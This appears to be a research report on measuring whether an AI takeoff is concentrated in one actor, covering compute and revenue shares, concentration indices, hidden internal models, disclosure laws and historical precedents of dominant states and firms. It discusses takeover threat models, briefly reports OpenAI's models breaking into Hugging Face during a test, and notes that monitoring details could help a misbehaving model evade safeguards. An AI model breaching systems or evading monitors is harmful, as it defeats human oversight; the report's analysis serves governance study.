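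The danger in a takeoff, however, is that turnover stops, and the HHI would give little warning. The fast-growing actor from the start of this report increases its share of the world's capacity from 1% to 84% in three years. If all its rivals are tiny, the HHI is about 56 after one year, 1,540 after two and 7,000 after three. It passes 1,800 early in the third year, less than eight weeks before the actor becomes larger than everyone else combined. The Commission normally calculates market shares over a whole year, which would delay the warning further.

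An HHI based on shares of copies or tokens can be far too low because it ignores differences in quality. In the invented example from the section on AI labour, an actor has 15% of all running copies, and each is worth ten of its rivals' copies. The actor adds 225 points to the HHI if all copies count equally, but about 4,100 if copies are weighted by quality. Revenue shares capture some of this difference, since customers pay more for better models, but they exclude models that developers keep to themselves.

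The most basic problem is that competition law is mainly concerned with market power, which the Commission defines as the ability, for a time, to keep prices above competitive levels or to keep output, quality or innovation below them. A developer that used its best AI only for its own research could gain enormous power without charging anyone more. And a firm with a very large market share may have little power over prices if small rivals can expand quickly. Concentration indices also have critics as measures of market power. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration can rise simply because efficient firms win customers.

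The two kinds of power are connected, though. Korinek and Vipra discuss how concentration in the market for much more capable AI could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power. One possible route is a loop that Akimitsu describes, drawing on the work of the economist Luigi Zingales, in which a firm uses its profits to gain political influence, then uses that influence to protect its profits. An index of market shares would pick up the first half of the loop, but it would miss an actor that gained power without first dominating a market.

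### Reasons to use the indices anyway

Concentration indices can be calculated from little data and compared across markets as different as chatbots and chip packaging. They also show whether the rest of the market consists of a few strong rivals or many weak ones, which the leader's share alone does not. If the leader has a 30% share, an HHI of 1,000 means that no rival has more than 10%, while an HHI of 2,700 means that at least one rival is nearly as large as the leader.

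Concentration indices are most useful for following one market over time with one method, because many of the errors then stay about the same. The HHI in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* fell by more than half between early 2023 and early 2026, which is good evidence that the market for language models was becoming less concentrated, even if the exact values are wrong. Different methods can still show opposite trends. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* finds that concentration in its network of business relationships rose between December 2022 and June 2026, and the five largest chip owners' combined share rose too. These trends are compatible, since more developers can compete for customers while renting their computers from fewer companies.

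Unlike outside researchers, competition authorities can also require companies to hand over private figures and can block some mergers well before any company has half of a market. The Commission's guidelines allow market shares to be based on measures other than sales, such as the number of users, the intensity of use and, in industries that invest heavily in innovation, spending on research and development. An authority could therefore calculate an HHI for the compute that developers devote to research. Unlike an HHI based on sales, it would include a company like Hanson's UberTool, which keeps its best technology to itself.

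## Which of these measures can be taken today, and what do they miss?

Outsiders can already track who owns AI chips, whose released model scores highest and how much Anthropic earns. They can't measure how much compute goes to research or how capable unreleased models are, and both would matter more in a local takeoff. The table rates each measure.

| Measure | Who publishes it | How often | Size of the error | What stays undisclosed |
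|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned share of compute | Epoch AI | Quarterly series, months late | Moderate, and a chip may count weeks or months before it runs | What owners use their chips for |
| Used share of compute | Epoch AI | First figures in September 2026, for December 2025 | About a quarter either way for OpenAI, more for Google DeepMind | The split between research and customers |
| Share of AI cognitive labour | Nobody regularly | One-off estimates | Several hundredfold | The number of copies and what they do inside the company |
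| Share of AI served | Google, and others occasionally | Quarterly for Google | Small for Google's own count, but there is no world total | Most other developers' tokens |
| Lead in months | Epoch AI and others | Days or weeks after a release | Six to ten months for one score, less for the gap between two | Unreleased models |
| Share of economic output | Anthropic in its filings, the press for OpenAI | Quarterly | Small for revenue, about twofold for value added | AI income inside Google and Meta |
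| Independence | Nobody, though analysts piece it together from filings | Irregularly | No agreed scale | Most supply contracts |
| Concentration index | Researchers and competition authorities | Occasionally | More than fivefold, depending on the market | Whatever the underlying shares leave out |

### Models that outsiders can't test

Epoch AI's own benchmark results don't cover models that a company uses only internally. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, argues that the gap between internal and public models hardly mattered until that spring, because each new model was only slightly better than the last.

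Claude Mythos Preview was a bigger step. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of the risk to the company's own systems. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave it only to selected partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. Their work probably contributed to the rise in disclosures that Epoch AI found in June, when 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

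OpenAI held first place on the public ECI at the time. Anthropic tracked its own models with its own version of the index and reported that Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend. For the first six weeks, outsiders had no scores for the model, and afterwards they relied mainly on the ones Anthropic chose to publish. They also couldn't compare it with any unreleased OpenAI models.

In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* links the results to the internal model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. OpenAI called this model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and began the Navier–Stokes work on 1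 September. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) dates Astra's release to about the same time, so OpenAI already had a more capable model when customers first got Astra.

The manuscripts show that the hidden model was strong at mathematics. They are weak evidence of its ability at software engineering, where GPT-6 Astra trailed a rival that it beat at mathematics. A company can also publish only its successes, though OpenAI did include statistics on how many problems the model had attempted.

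Some models are never released. In August 2026, Anthropic had no plans to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The public learned of another unreleased model because of an accident in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Gizmodo reports that one of them was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release.

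### How long do models stay inside?

Companies rarely disclose when staff start using a model, so most known delays between internal use and release are minimums. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-4's internal use before release at about six months. OpenAI had finished the main part of GPT-4's training about seven months before release, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*. Delaney and colleagues give three weeks for GPT-5, but that is only the time METR had to test it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra about five weeks before the model's release.

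| Model | In internal use by | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Autumn 2022 | March 2023 | About six months |
| GPT-5 | July 2025 | August 2025 | At least three weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, partners only | Six weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 1 August 2026 | Early September 2026 | At least five weeks |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 1 September 2026 | Still internal on 6 October 2026 | More than five weeks |
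| Anthropic's "Model 2" | August 2026 | None planned in August | Unknown |

The general public waited much longer than Anthropic's partners for a model as good as Mythos Preview. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), fifteen weeks after staff had begun using Mythos Preview. Anthropic described Fable 5's underlying model as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, but soon suspended access to it. In late June, *Model access for third-parties* noted that the public could not buy the most powerful internal models at any price. Anthropic later restored access.

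These delays suggest that publicly released models now usually spend one to four months inside the company first. *Model access for third-parties* offers a guess that public models will lag the best internal ones by three to six months, and predicts that government involvement and safety checks will lengthen the wait. In one case that supports this, OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 by weeks after the US government raised concerns about cybersecurity (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). Delaney and colleagues add that companies may hesitate to sell models that speed up AI research, because their competitors would benefit.

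The need for revenue, however, gives AI companies a reason to keep selling stronger models, as a commenter on the forum post pointed out. The post gave perhaps a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last that anyone could buy, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since sold stronger ones.

A delay distorts the measured lead only if it differs between developers:

measured lead = true lead − (leader's delay − rival's delay)

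Suppose two developers both improve by 14 ECI points a year. The leader's best internal model scores 172 and its rival's scores 169.7, so the true lead is two months. If the leader holds every model back for three months and the rival releases immediately, the leader's best public model scores 168.5, and the rival appears to be a month ahead.

Any true lead shorter than three months would be reversed in the same way. First place on the ECI has typically lasted about seven weeks, so a gap between the top two developers' released models is poor evidence of which developer has the better model internally.

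The same delay also hides more as progress speeds up. *Model access for third-parties* cites a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project in which the best internal AI in February 2029 makes software research 84 times as fast, while an AI three months older makes it only nine times as fast. The post warns that these figures overstate the disadvantage for outsiders, who would mostly work in fields where AI helps less. But AI research is largely software research, so the warning applies much less to a rival developer.

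### Compute used for research

Counting a company's chips is easier than finding out what they are used for. Epoch AI can't tell whether most of the largest owners' compute goes to cloud customers, internal AI labs or other products.

Satellite images show how big a data centre is and how much cooling equipment it has, and the cooling limits how much power its computers can draw. Epoch maps many of the largest sites, but those it maps hold a minority of the world's AI compute. Images also can't show who is using a building. When SpaceX rented the computers in its first Memphis data centre to Anthropic, it didn't need to change the outside of the building.

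The pattern of a data centre's power use could in principle help distinguish research from serving users, because users' requests rise and fall during the day while a training run continues through the night. However, power companies rarely publish a single customer's power use, and a developer can fill the quiet hours with experiments.

Spending is more informative for a company that publishes accounts, because American firms report research and development separately from the cost of serving customers. But the research figure includes salaries as well as compute, and Alphabet's figure covers far more than DeepMind.

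Outsiders can also estimate research compute by subtracting the compute a developer needs to serve customers from its total, but this magnifies the errors. Suppose a developer has a million H100e, give or take 25%, and serves customers with half a million, give or take 30%. That leaves half a million for research, but the true figure could be as low as 100,000 or as high as 900,000 if both errors are at their limits in opposite directions.

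### What disclosure laws require

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish their total compute or the share they use for research. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and RAISE takes effect in January 2027. Delaney and colleagues say the two laws have nearly the same text. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, and must review their safeguards before using a frontier model extensively inside the company. They must also give the state a summary of their risks from internal use "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule".

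These summaries are confidential, and the laws let developers decide most of what goes into them. A developer could comply by carefully describing its safeguards, without reporting how many copies of its models it runs or how far its internal model is ahead of its public one.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but this threshold is too low to be informative. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents for research and training. Running at 40% of their rated speed, they could perform that many operations in under two days.

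Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors could check what a company tells the state, but an audit need not make any figure for compute or internal use public.

European rules come closer to providing the information needed to measure locality. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document the compute used to train a general-purpose model, and regulators can request the documents. Companies that have signed the accompanying Code of Practice must also describe how they use a model, including to develop other models. Delaney and colleagues note that the Act does not specify whether it covers purely internal use.

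### Proposals for better reporting

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that developers report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The reports would describe how developers' internal models differ in ability from their public ones, how long AI agents work without human direction, and what proportion of internal AI use runs on internally deployed models. Delaney and colleagues propose a new report whenever a substantially more capable model enters internal use, with evidence of how much the model contributes to the company's research.

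Disclosing the difference in ability between internal and public models would help most in measuring locality, because outsiders could then correct the measured lead. Charnock and colleagues include it among the four disclosures they would prioritize.

The proposed compute figure, the percentage of a developer's internal AI use that runs on internally deployed models, would help much less. It could be 80% whether internal use took 2% of the developer's chips or half of them. The proposal also counts a released model as internally deployed if staff use it for AI research, so the percentage could rise without any hidden model. To measure locality, we would need the developer's total compute and the fractions that go to training, experiments, AI research labour and customers.

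Developers have good reason to object to publishing such figures, because a jump in training compute could reveal a new model to competitors long before its release. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing delayed or rounded figures and giving the details to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality. They point out that Anthropic has already disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview.

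Publishing such figures could also make a race worse, since a developer that sees a rival moving chips into research may do the same. Charnock and colleagues would keep the figures confidential, but then the public could not tell how local a takeoff was becoming. A partial solution is to publish combined figures. The US Census Bureau, for example, collects confidential returns from firms and publishes the combined share of the largest four in an industry. A regulator could do this for research compute, although with only about five developers, each could subtract its own figure and learn a good deal about the others.

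Security is a weaker objection to disclosing these figures than to disclosing how a company monitors its AI. Details of monitoring could help a thief or a misbehaving model evade the safeguards, and Delaney and colleagues would put information about defences against insiders in a confidential annex. Total compute reveals nothing of that kind, but news that a company has a much stronger hidden model might attract thieves.

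The reports would also be hard to verify. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate what its internal models can do, but think it has little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later expose the deception. That seems too optimistic for a developer with a large secret lead, which would have more to lose than its rivals from reporting honestly.

Direct testing would be more reliable. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. METR could estimate the hidden lead by running the same benchmarks on all four companies' models, and publish it as a range. This would work only if each company had shown METR its best model.

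## What shares and leads did dominant powers and firms hold in the past?

Britain produced about 9% of the world's output at its nineteenth-century height, and the United States produced about 27% in 1950. Each was the leading power of its day, but neither came near half of world output. Standard Oil and IBM held 70% to 90% of their markets and kept most of that share for decades. In the weapons and rocket races of the Cold War, whichever superpower was behind took between one month and five years to catch up.

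### Did Britain's share rise eightfold?

Davidson argues, partly from Britain's history, that one country could outgrow the world. According to Forethought, Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States from about 25% today to about 70%. The standard source for such figures is Angus Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001), which adjusts for price differences between countries.

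| Share of world GDP, % | 1500 | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| United States | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 19.1 | 27.3 |
| China | 25.0 | 22.3 | 32.9 | 17.2 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| India | 24.5 | 24.4 | 16.0 | 12.2 | 7.6 | 4.2 |

Britain's share took from 1500 to 1870 to rise eightfold. A footnote to the Forethought essay gives the period as 1500 to 1900, most of which came before the steam engine. Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development* uses 1700 to 1870 as the period covering the industrial revolution, and Britain's share rose only 3.2-fold in those years. Even that may be slightly high, because Maddison's figures imply that British output per person grew by 0.55% a year, while Broadberry puts the growth at 0.48%.

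The correction lowers Davidson's forecast. Davidson starts from a ratio of 1:3 between American output and everyone else's, and multiplies it by eight to get 8:3, or a 73% share for the US. Multiplying by 3.2 instead gives 51%, just over half, the level above which Davidson thinks a country could go on to outgrow the rest. China, which starts at 20%, would reach 44% rather than two thirds.

About half of Britain's threefold rise in its share of world output came from population growth. Between 1700 and 1870, its population grew 3.7-fold while the world's doubled, and its output per person grew 2.6-fold while the world's grew 1.4-fold. The American share rose faster, growing more than tenfold between 1820 and 1913, and depended even more on population growth, as the population went from 10 million to 98 million. For an AI developer, running more copies of its AI is the equivalent of population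 growth, and improving each copy is the equivalent of raising output per person.

The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated in 1982 that Britain's share of the world's manufacturing rose twelvefold, from 1.9% in 1750 to 22.9% in 1880. The eightfold figure is therefore too high for Britain's output during the industrial revolution and too low for its manufacturing.

In January 2026, the White House published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which asks whether AI could bring a second Great Divergence, the historians' name for the way industrial countries pulled away from the others. According to Maddison's figures, the combined share of world output held by Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand rose from 25% in 1820 to 55% in 1913. Britain, where industrialization began, never exceeded about 9%, and by 1870 the United States was producing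 almost as much as Britain. In the terms of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, the industrial revolution was global among the countries that joined it, but it left most of humanity behind.

### Half of the world in 1945?

The United States probably produced about a third of the world's output at the end of the Second World War, rather than the half that is often claimed. Maddison published no world total for 1945, but his annual series puts American output that year at about $1.64 trillion in 1990 prices, 13% above its level in 1950. If that was half of the world's output, the rest of the world also produced $1.64 trillion, and would have had to grow by 19% a year to reach the $3.88 trillion it produced in 1950. Such fast growth is hard to believe, because India, Africa and Latin America were not rebuilding from ruins the way Germany and Japan were. If the American share was about one third, the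 rest of the world would have had to grow by only 3% to 4% a year.

The claim is roughly right for manufacturing. Paul Kennedy's history *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) puts the United States' share in 1945 at more than half of the world's manufacturing, but only a third of the world's production of all goods. Bairoch's figure for manufacturing in 1953 is 44.7%. Estimates that convert currencies at market exchange rates also give rich countries larger shares than Maddison's do, because a dollar buys more in a poor country.

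### Indices of national power

Political scientists have tried to measure power more directly. The Correlates of War project publishes a Composite Index of National Capability, which is the unweighted average of a state's shares of world population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. The United States had about 38% in 1945 and about 28% in 1950.

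| Measure | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| World GDP (Maddison) | 9% in 1870 | 27% in 1950 |
| World manufacturing (Bairoch) | 20% in 1860, 23% in 1880 | 45% in 1953 |
| Capability index | about a quarter in 1870 | about 28% in 1950 |

For Britain, the choice of measure changes the answer by a factor of two and a half.

Shares depend on what the total includes, as much here as for compute. Britain scores about a third on the capability index in 1816, partly because the project recognised only 23 states in that year. It did not count China as a member of the system until 1860, and it never counted colonies. Shares also depend on what counts as part of the actor. Adding India, then under British rule, raises Britain's share of world GDP in 1870 from 9% to 21%. Deciding whether to include India is much like deciding whether to count a cloud company's chips as its tenant's.

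Because the index does not account for quality, it favours populous countries. By the early 2000s it rated China above the United States, which few soldiers or diplomats would have accepted at the time. Counting AI copies without weighting them by quality has the same defect.

Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey (1972) also built an index of how concentrated capability was among the major powers. With N states holding shares s, written as fractions of one, it is:

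concentration = √[(sum of s² − 1/N) ÷ (1 − 1/N)]

The sum of squares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting 1/N removes the part that comes only from having few members, so the formula gives 0 when all states have equal shares and 1 when one state has everything. In the three researchers' series, the index was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3, and it rose to about 0.4 just after the Second World War. Applied to the compute of the five AI developers at the end of 2025, the formula gives 0.17. An American regulator would call that market highly concentrated, but shares that even would be unusual among great powers. The researchers tested whether concentration prevents war and found that it went with more war in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth.

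In *Seapower in Global Politics, 1494–1993* (1988), George Modelski and William Thompson count a state as the world power only if it comes out of a major war with at least half of the global powers' combined naval strength. They measured this strength by counting the capital ships of each age, from sailing ships with a minimum number of guns to aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines. Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain (twice) and the United States qualified. They chose navies because a state with the strongest army could dominate its neighbours, but only a fleet could reach the whole world.

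Britain met the rule of holding half of the leading navies' strength after the Napoleonic Wars, when it had about 5% of world output. China then had 33%, but lost the Opium War of 1839–42 to a British fleet. This is the best historical evidence that an actor with a small share of output can be dominant if it has most of whatever decides a conflict.

The rule is weak as a threshold, though. It rests on only five cases, and Modelski and Thompson included the 50% in their definition rather than finding from the cases that half was enough. The United States also passed half partly because the war had sunk the Japanese fleet, so its share was as much a result of victory as a cause. The closest equivalent in AI would be holding half of the leading developers' total compute. OpenAI had 28% of that total.

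### Standard Oil and IBM

Firms have held much larger shares than states, but of much smaller totals, such as the output of one national industry. Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil around 1880. Its share had fallen to about 64% by the time the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911, because new oilfields in Texas had produced new rivals and demand had begun to shift from lamp oil to petrol.

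Standard Oil's 90% share also depends on whether the market is the United States or the world. In 1880 the United States produced most of the world's oil, so Standard's world share was nearly as large as its American share. By 1900 Russia was producing about half of the world's oil. Standard still refined about 85% of American oil, but that was probably less than two fifths of the world's.

IBM had about 70% of the American market for mainframes, the large computers that companies and governments used, through the 1960s and much of the 1970s. The government sued to break it up in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982. IBM still makes most of the world's mainframes, but smaller computers made mainframes a minor part of computing, and in 1993 IBM reported a loss of $8 billion. Someone tracking only its share of mainframes would have missed its decline, and a measure of AI concentration tied to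 one kind of chip or model could miss a similar shift.

Both firms were small relative to the world economy. IBM's revenue in 1980 was about $26 billion, a little over 0.2% of gross world product. People did not expect IBM to take over the world, even though its share was about three times Anthropic's in late 2026.

### How long did the second state take to catch up?

Bostrom looked for typical leads in six technologies that twentieth-century superpowers considered strategically important. The last column below shows how much some of these leads depend on what counts as catching up.

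| Technology | First | Second | Gap, months | With another definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 | |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union | 36 | 9, counting the simpler Soviet design of 1953 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 | |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 | 10, counting only flights into orbit |
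| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 | Soviet lead of 15, by first full-range test |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 | |

The gaps average about 26 months, but no single race was close to that. Three of the gaps were four months or less, and three were three years or more. The winner of the missile race also depends on the milestone used. The Soviet Union flew a long-range missile first, but the United States put one into service first. Similarly, one AI developer may have the better internal model while another has the better product.

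Spies and published research helped followers close several of these gaps sooner, and just knowing that something can be done encourages others to try. Bostrom notes that leads have shrunk over the centuries. In an early case, China kept silk-making secret for more than two thousand years.

He also considers public-key cryptography, a case closer to software. Academics published two of its central ideas in 1976 and 1978, but it later emerged that cryptographers at a British intelligence agency had known of them since the early 1970s. The agency had a secret lead of several years in ideas alone, which required no factory that outsiders might have noticed. Britain gained little because the agency made almost no use of the discovery.

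Bostrom concludes that leads of a few months to a few years are typical, and compares them with the length of a takeoff. The leader would finish a takeoff lasting days before anyone else started, while several projects would go through a takeoff lasting decades together. For takeoffs of intermediate length, the outcome depends on when progress is fastest. Suppose a project takes nine months to reach the point where its AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. A leader with a six-month start finishes in month 12. Its rival reaches the nine-month point only in month 15, so the leader has three months in which it is vastly more capable. With a two-month start, which is closer to the gaps between today's public models, the rival passes that point in month 11, before the leader has finished.

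A lead also has to be usable. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years and did not bring world domination. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities during this monopoly. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. The size of the American arsenal supports this doubt, at least for the first years, since the United States had only about nine bombs in 1946. By 1949 it had well over a hundred.

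### Hanson's objection

Hanson thinks nuclear weapons and rockets are the wrong comparison for AI. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book, he argued that they lead readers to expect an AI project of similar size, complexity and secrecy. A bomb is one device, but intelligence, in his view, is a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which needs its own well-made parts. He argued that a system that innovates better than the rest of the world would need thousands of better parts, far more than one project of that size could invent. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and imagining a blacksmith forging it.

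Part of Hanson's argument now looks wrong. Developers train a single model on a huge range of text and get a system that can write programs, translate and prove theorems, without building a separate part for each. Improving the general method improves most of these abilities together, which he thought unlikely.

Hanson's point about size has held up better. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion over three years, or roughly 0.1% of world output a year if the United States produced a third of that output. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026 were 0.07% of world output. So a leading AI developer is about as large, relative to the world economy, as the projects Hanson considered too small, although it can add the labour of its own AI systems to that of its staff.

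The strongest part of the objection is that a lead in AI differs in kind from a lead in nuclear weapons. A state either has a working bomb or doesn't, and for four years only the United States had one. AI capability comes in degrees, developers sell most of it, and a rival two months behind has a product nearly as good. Bostrom's gaps are therefore a fair guide to how long a determined rival takes to repeat a known achievement, but a poor guide to how much the leader can do in the meantime.

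### From states to a single developer

States gained economic share slowly. Even during its fastest rise, from 1870 to 1913, the United States took about 39 years to double its share of world output. In Epoch AI's illustration of two growing AI labs, their combined share of compute doubles in two and a half years. Britain's rivals had generations to copy its machines, hire its engineers and build their own navies, whereas an AI developer's rivals might have a year or two to respond. However, copying software is also much quicker than building railways.

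States also had territory, armies and the power to tax, and they kept their land and people even if they lost foreign customers. Anthropic, by contrast, could lose a large part of its computers on 90 days' notice. Grace points out that the United States was already a large fraction of the world when it built the atomic bomb, and that a small group inside the country could hardly have used it to take over.

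The East India Company is the nearest thing to an exception. It reached the scale of a great power, but it had to become a kind of state to do so. From 1765 it collected taxes in Bengal, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of more than 200,000 men and ruled much of India, which then produced 16% of world output. Parliament put the company under government supervision in 1784, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858.

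Paul Christiano expects something similar with AI. In the reading group, he argued that governments are more likely to seize the assets of an economically dominant firm than such a firm is to seize anyone else's. He reasoned partly that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would still have only a modest fraction of world output if it became 10,000 times as productive. The leading developers have grown considerably since 2014. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow only about 1,500-fold to equal the output of everyone else, but that is still much more growth than any state needed.

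Nuclear weapons have also reduced the power that a large economic share gives a state. In an exchange under the Forethought essay, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet the United States can dominate neither. Before 1945 a state's ability to defend itself depended largely on the size of its economy, but a state that can answer any attack with nuclear weapons no longer needs a large economy to do so. Davidson replied that a big enough economic lead would in time bring the technology to disable those weapons. Even if he is right, shares from Britain's century probably understate the share an actor would need to dominate today.

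Other cases suggest the opposite, that an actor can win without a large share. In 1500, according to Maddison, Spain's economy was only about one and a half times the size of Mexico's, and Cortés set out with a few hundred men. Measures of output or population would not have predicted his victory. Readers in Grace's group disagreed over how much his weapons contributed to it, since local enemies of the Aztecs joined him in large numbers and European diseases caused many of the deaths.

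Christiano described one way a small firm could become dominant before governments reacted. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable resource in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources at the old prices might hold 90% at the new ones. He thought this unlikely because the change would have to be both fast and unexpected. Investors and governments now watch AI closely, so a surprise on that scale is less likely, except from the part of a developer's work that outsiders can't see.

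## How large a share would count as local?

No particular share makes a takeoff local. The best argument is for one half, because an actor with more than everyone else combined might keep outgrowing them even if they all cooperated. That argument works only if growth keeps speeding up and the others can't copy the leader. How a share is changing can also matter more than its size. If an actor has 10% of the world's AI compute and its compute grows tenfold each year relative to everyone else's, it is closer to dominance than an actor that stays at 40%.

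### Four possible cut-offs

The weakest cut-off is having more than any one rival. OpenAI probably met it for compute at the end of 2025 with about 11% of the world's operating total, and few people would call that a local takeoff. People also confuse this cut-off with the much stricter one of having more than all rivals combined. Kokotajlo once suggested that a project with more compute than the others would pull ahead, meaning more than any other single project. Christiano took him to mean more than all the others together, and objected that such a project would already account for a large fraction of the world's spending, like a coalition of states.

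An actor has more than all its rivals together only if it holds over half of the total. Hanson describes foom this way, as one small team's AI becoming more effective than the rest of the world put together. A reader replying to Matthew Barnett, a researcher who had collected definitions of takeoff, similarly defined an "individual takeoff" as one in which a single company or system produces most of humanity's economic output. For cases where no system dominates, the reader distinguished a "collective takeoff", in which humanity benefits widely, from a "multipolar" one, in which AI systems compete destructively. A share below one half is compatible with either.

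Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for world domination, isn't tied to any particular share. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that it depends on the actor's situation, since a technology that could have given an actor control of the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. This cut-off is the closest to what people fear about a local takeoff, but the hardest to measure in advance.

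The strictest cut-off is a share of nearly 100%. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study of two competing blocs, uses a 100-fold income gap within 20 years as a benchmark for extreme dominance. The leader would then have 99% of the two blocs' combined income. A share that large would confirm that a takeoff had been local, but it would come too late to serve as a warning. Competition law and naval history suggest other cut-offs, but these are for market power and sea power, not AI takeoff.

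### Davidson's argument for one half

In an essay for Forethought, Davidson asks whether a country could come to dominate the world economically without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their shares of world output never change. AGI that could do both mental and physical work might end this stability, because a country could add workers by building computers and robots, then use their output to build more. Growth would then become superexponential, meaning the growth rate itself would keep rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

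The essay illustrates the argument with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, and Y(t) is its output after t years. The constant k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. At any moment the country's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose two economies that don't trade start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 0.001.

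| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 6% | 40 | 4% | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 15% | 67 | 7% | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 60% | 100 | 10% | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 150% | 111 | 11% | 93% |

The smaller economy is always 8.3 years behind, the time it takes to grow from 40 to 60, but the same delay means a larger gap in output as growth speeds up. In a similar example from Davidson, a country whose output is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3% a year. If output eventually doubles every two years, those 14 years allow for seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much. Davidson thinks the doubling time could eventually fall to weeks.

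The equation can describe only part of a takeoff, since it gives the larger economy infinite output after 16.7 years. The point at which growth stops matters a lot for an actor that starts just above half. If two economies start at 60 and 40, their total output has to grow about sevenfold before the larger one has 86%. If they start at 51 and 49, it has to grow about a hundredfold before the larger one has 89%. If technology reached its limits after a tenfold rise in output, an actor that started with a bare majority would still have a fairly modest one.

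### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

Without trade, the largest economy ends up with most of world output even if it starts with far less than half. Suppose one economy has 25% of world output, five others have 15% each, and k is again 0.001. After 39 years, the largest has 85%. But countries that trade can use each other's goods and ideas, so a group of them grows more like one large economy. If the five smaller economies trade freely with each other, they start as a bloc with 75%, and the other economy's share falls from 25% to less than 5% in 12 years.

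This is why Davidson sets the cut-off at half of world output rather than at having the largest share. A country with more than half can refuse to trade and still outgrow everyone else. It can also keep trading but accept only deals that preserve its lead, because the others know it could do without them. A country with a quarter can't make this threat, since refusing to trade would shrink its share towards zero. Davidson thinks the United States might pass one half through its lead in AI, although the argument relies partly on an exaggerated figure for Britain's rise. By Davidson's figures, the United States and its allies already have about 50.5%, but it would take an enormous amount of growth to turn such a thin majority into dominance.

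Whether one half is necessary depends on how well the rivals cooperate. Kokotajlo argued that a leading project could keep its discoveries secret while learning from everyone else's, because a coalition of most of the world has too many members to prevent leaks. A project with much less than half might then pull ahead. Christiano replied that a project that sells nothing has less money for research and computers than competitors that sell their technology, so it should fall behind. Kokotajlo answered that investors or a rich parent company can pay for years of secrecy. Today's AI developers can rely on such funding, but this becomes harder as growth speeds up, because investors who are rich one year may be relatively poor the next.

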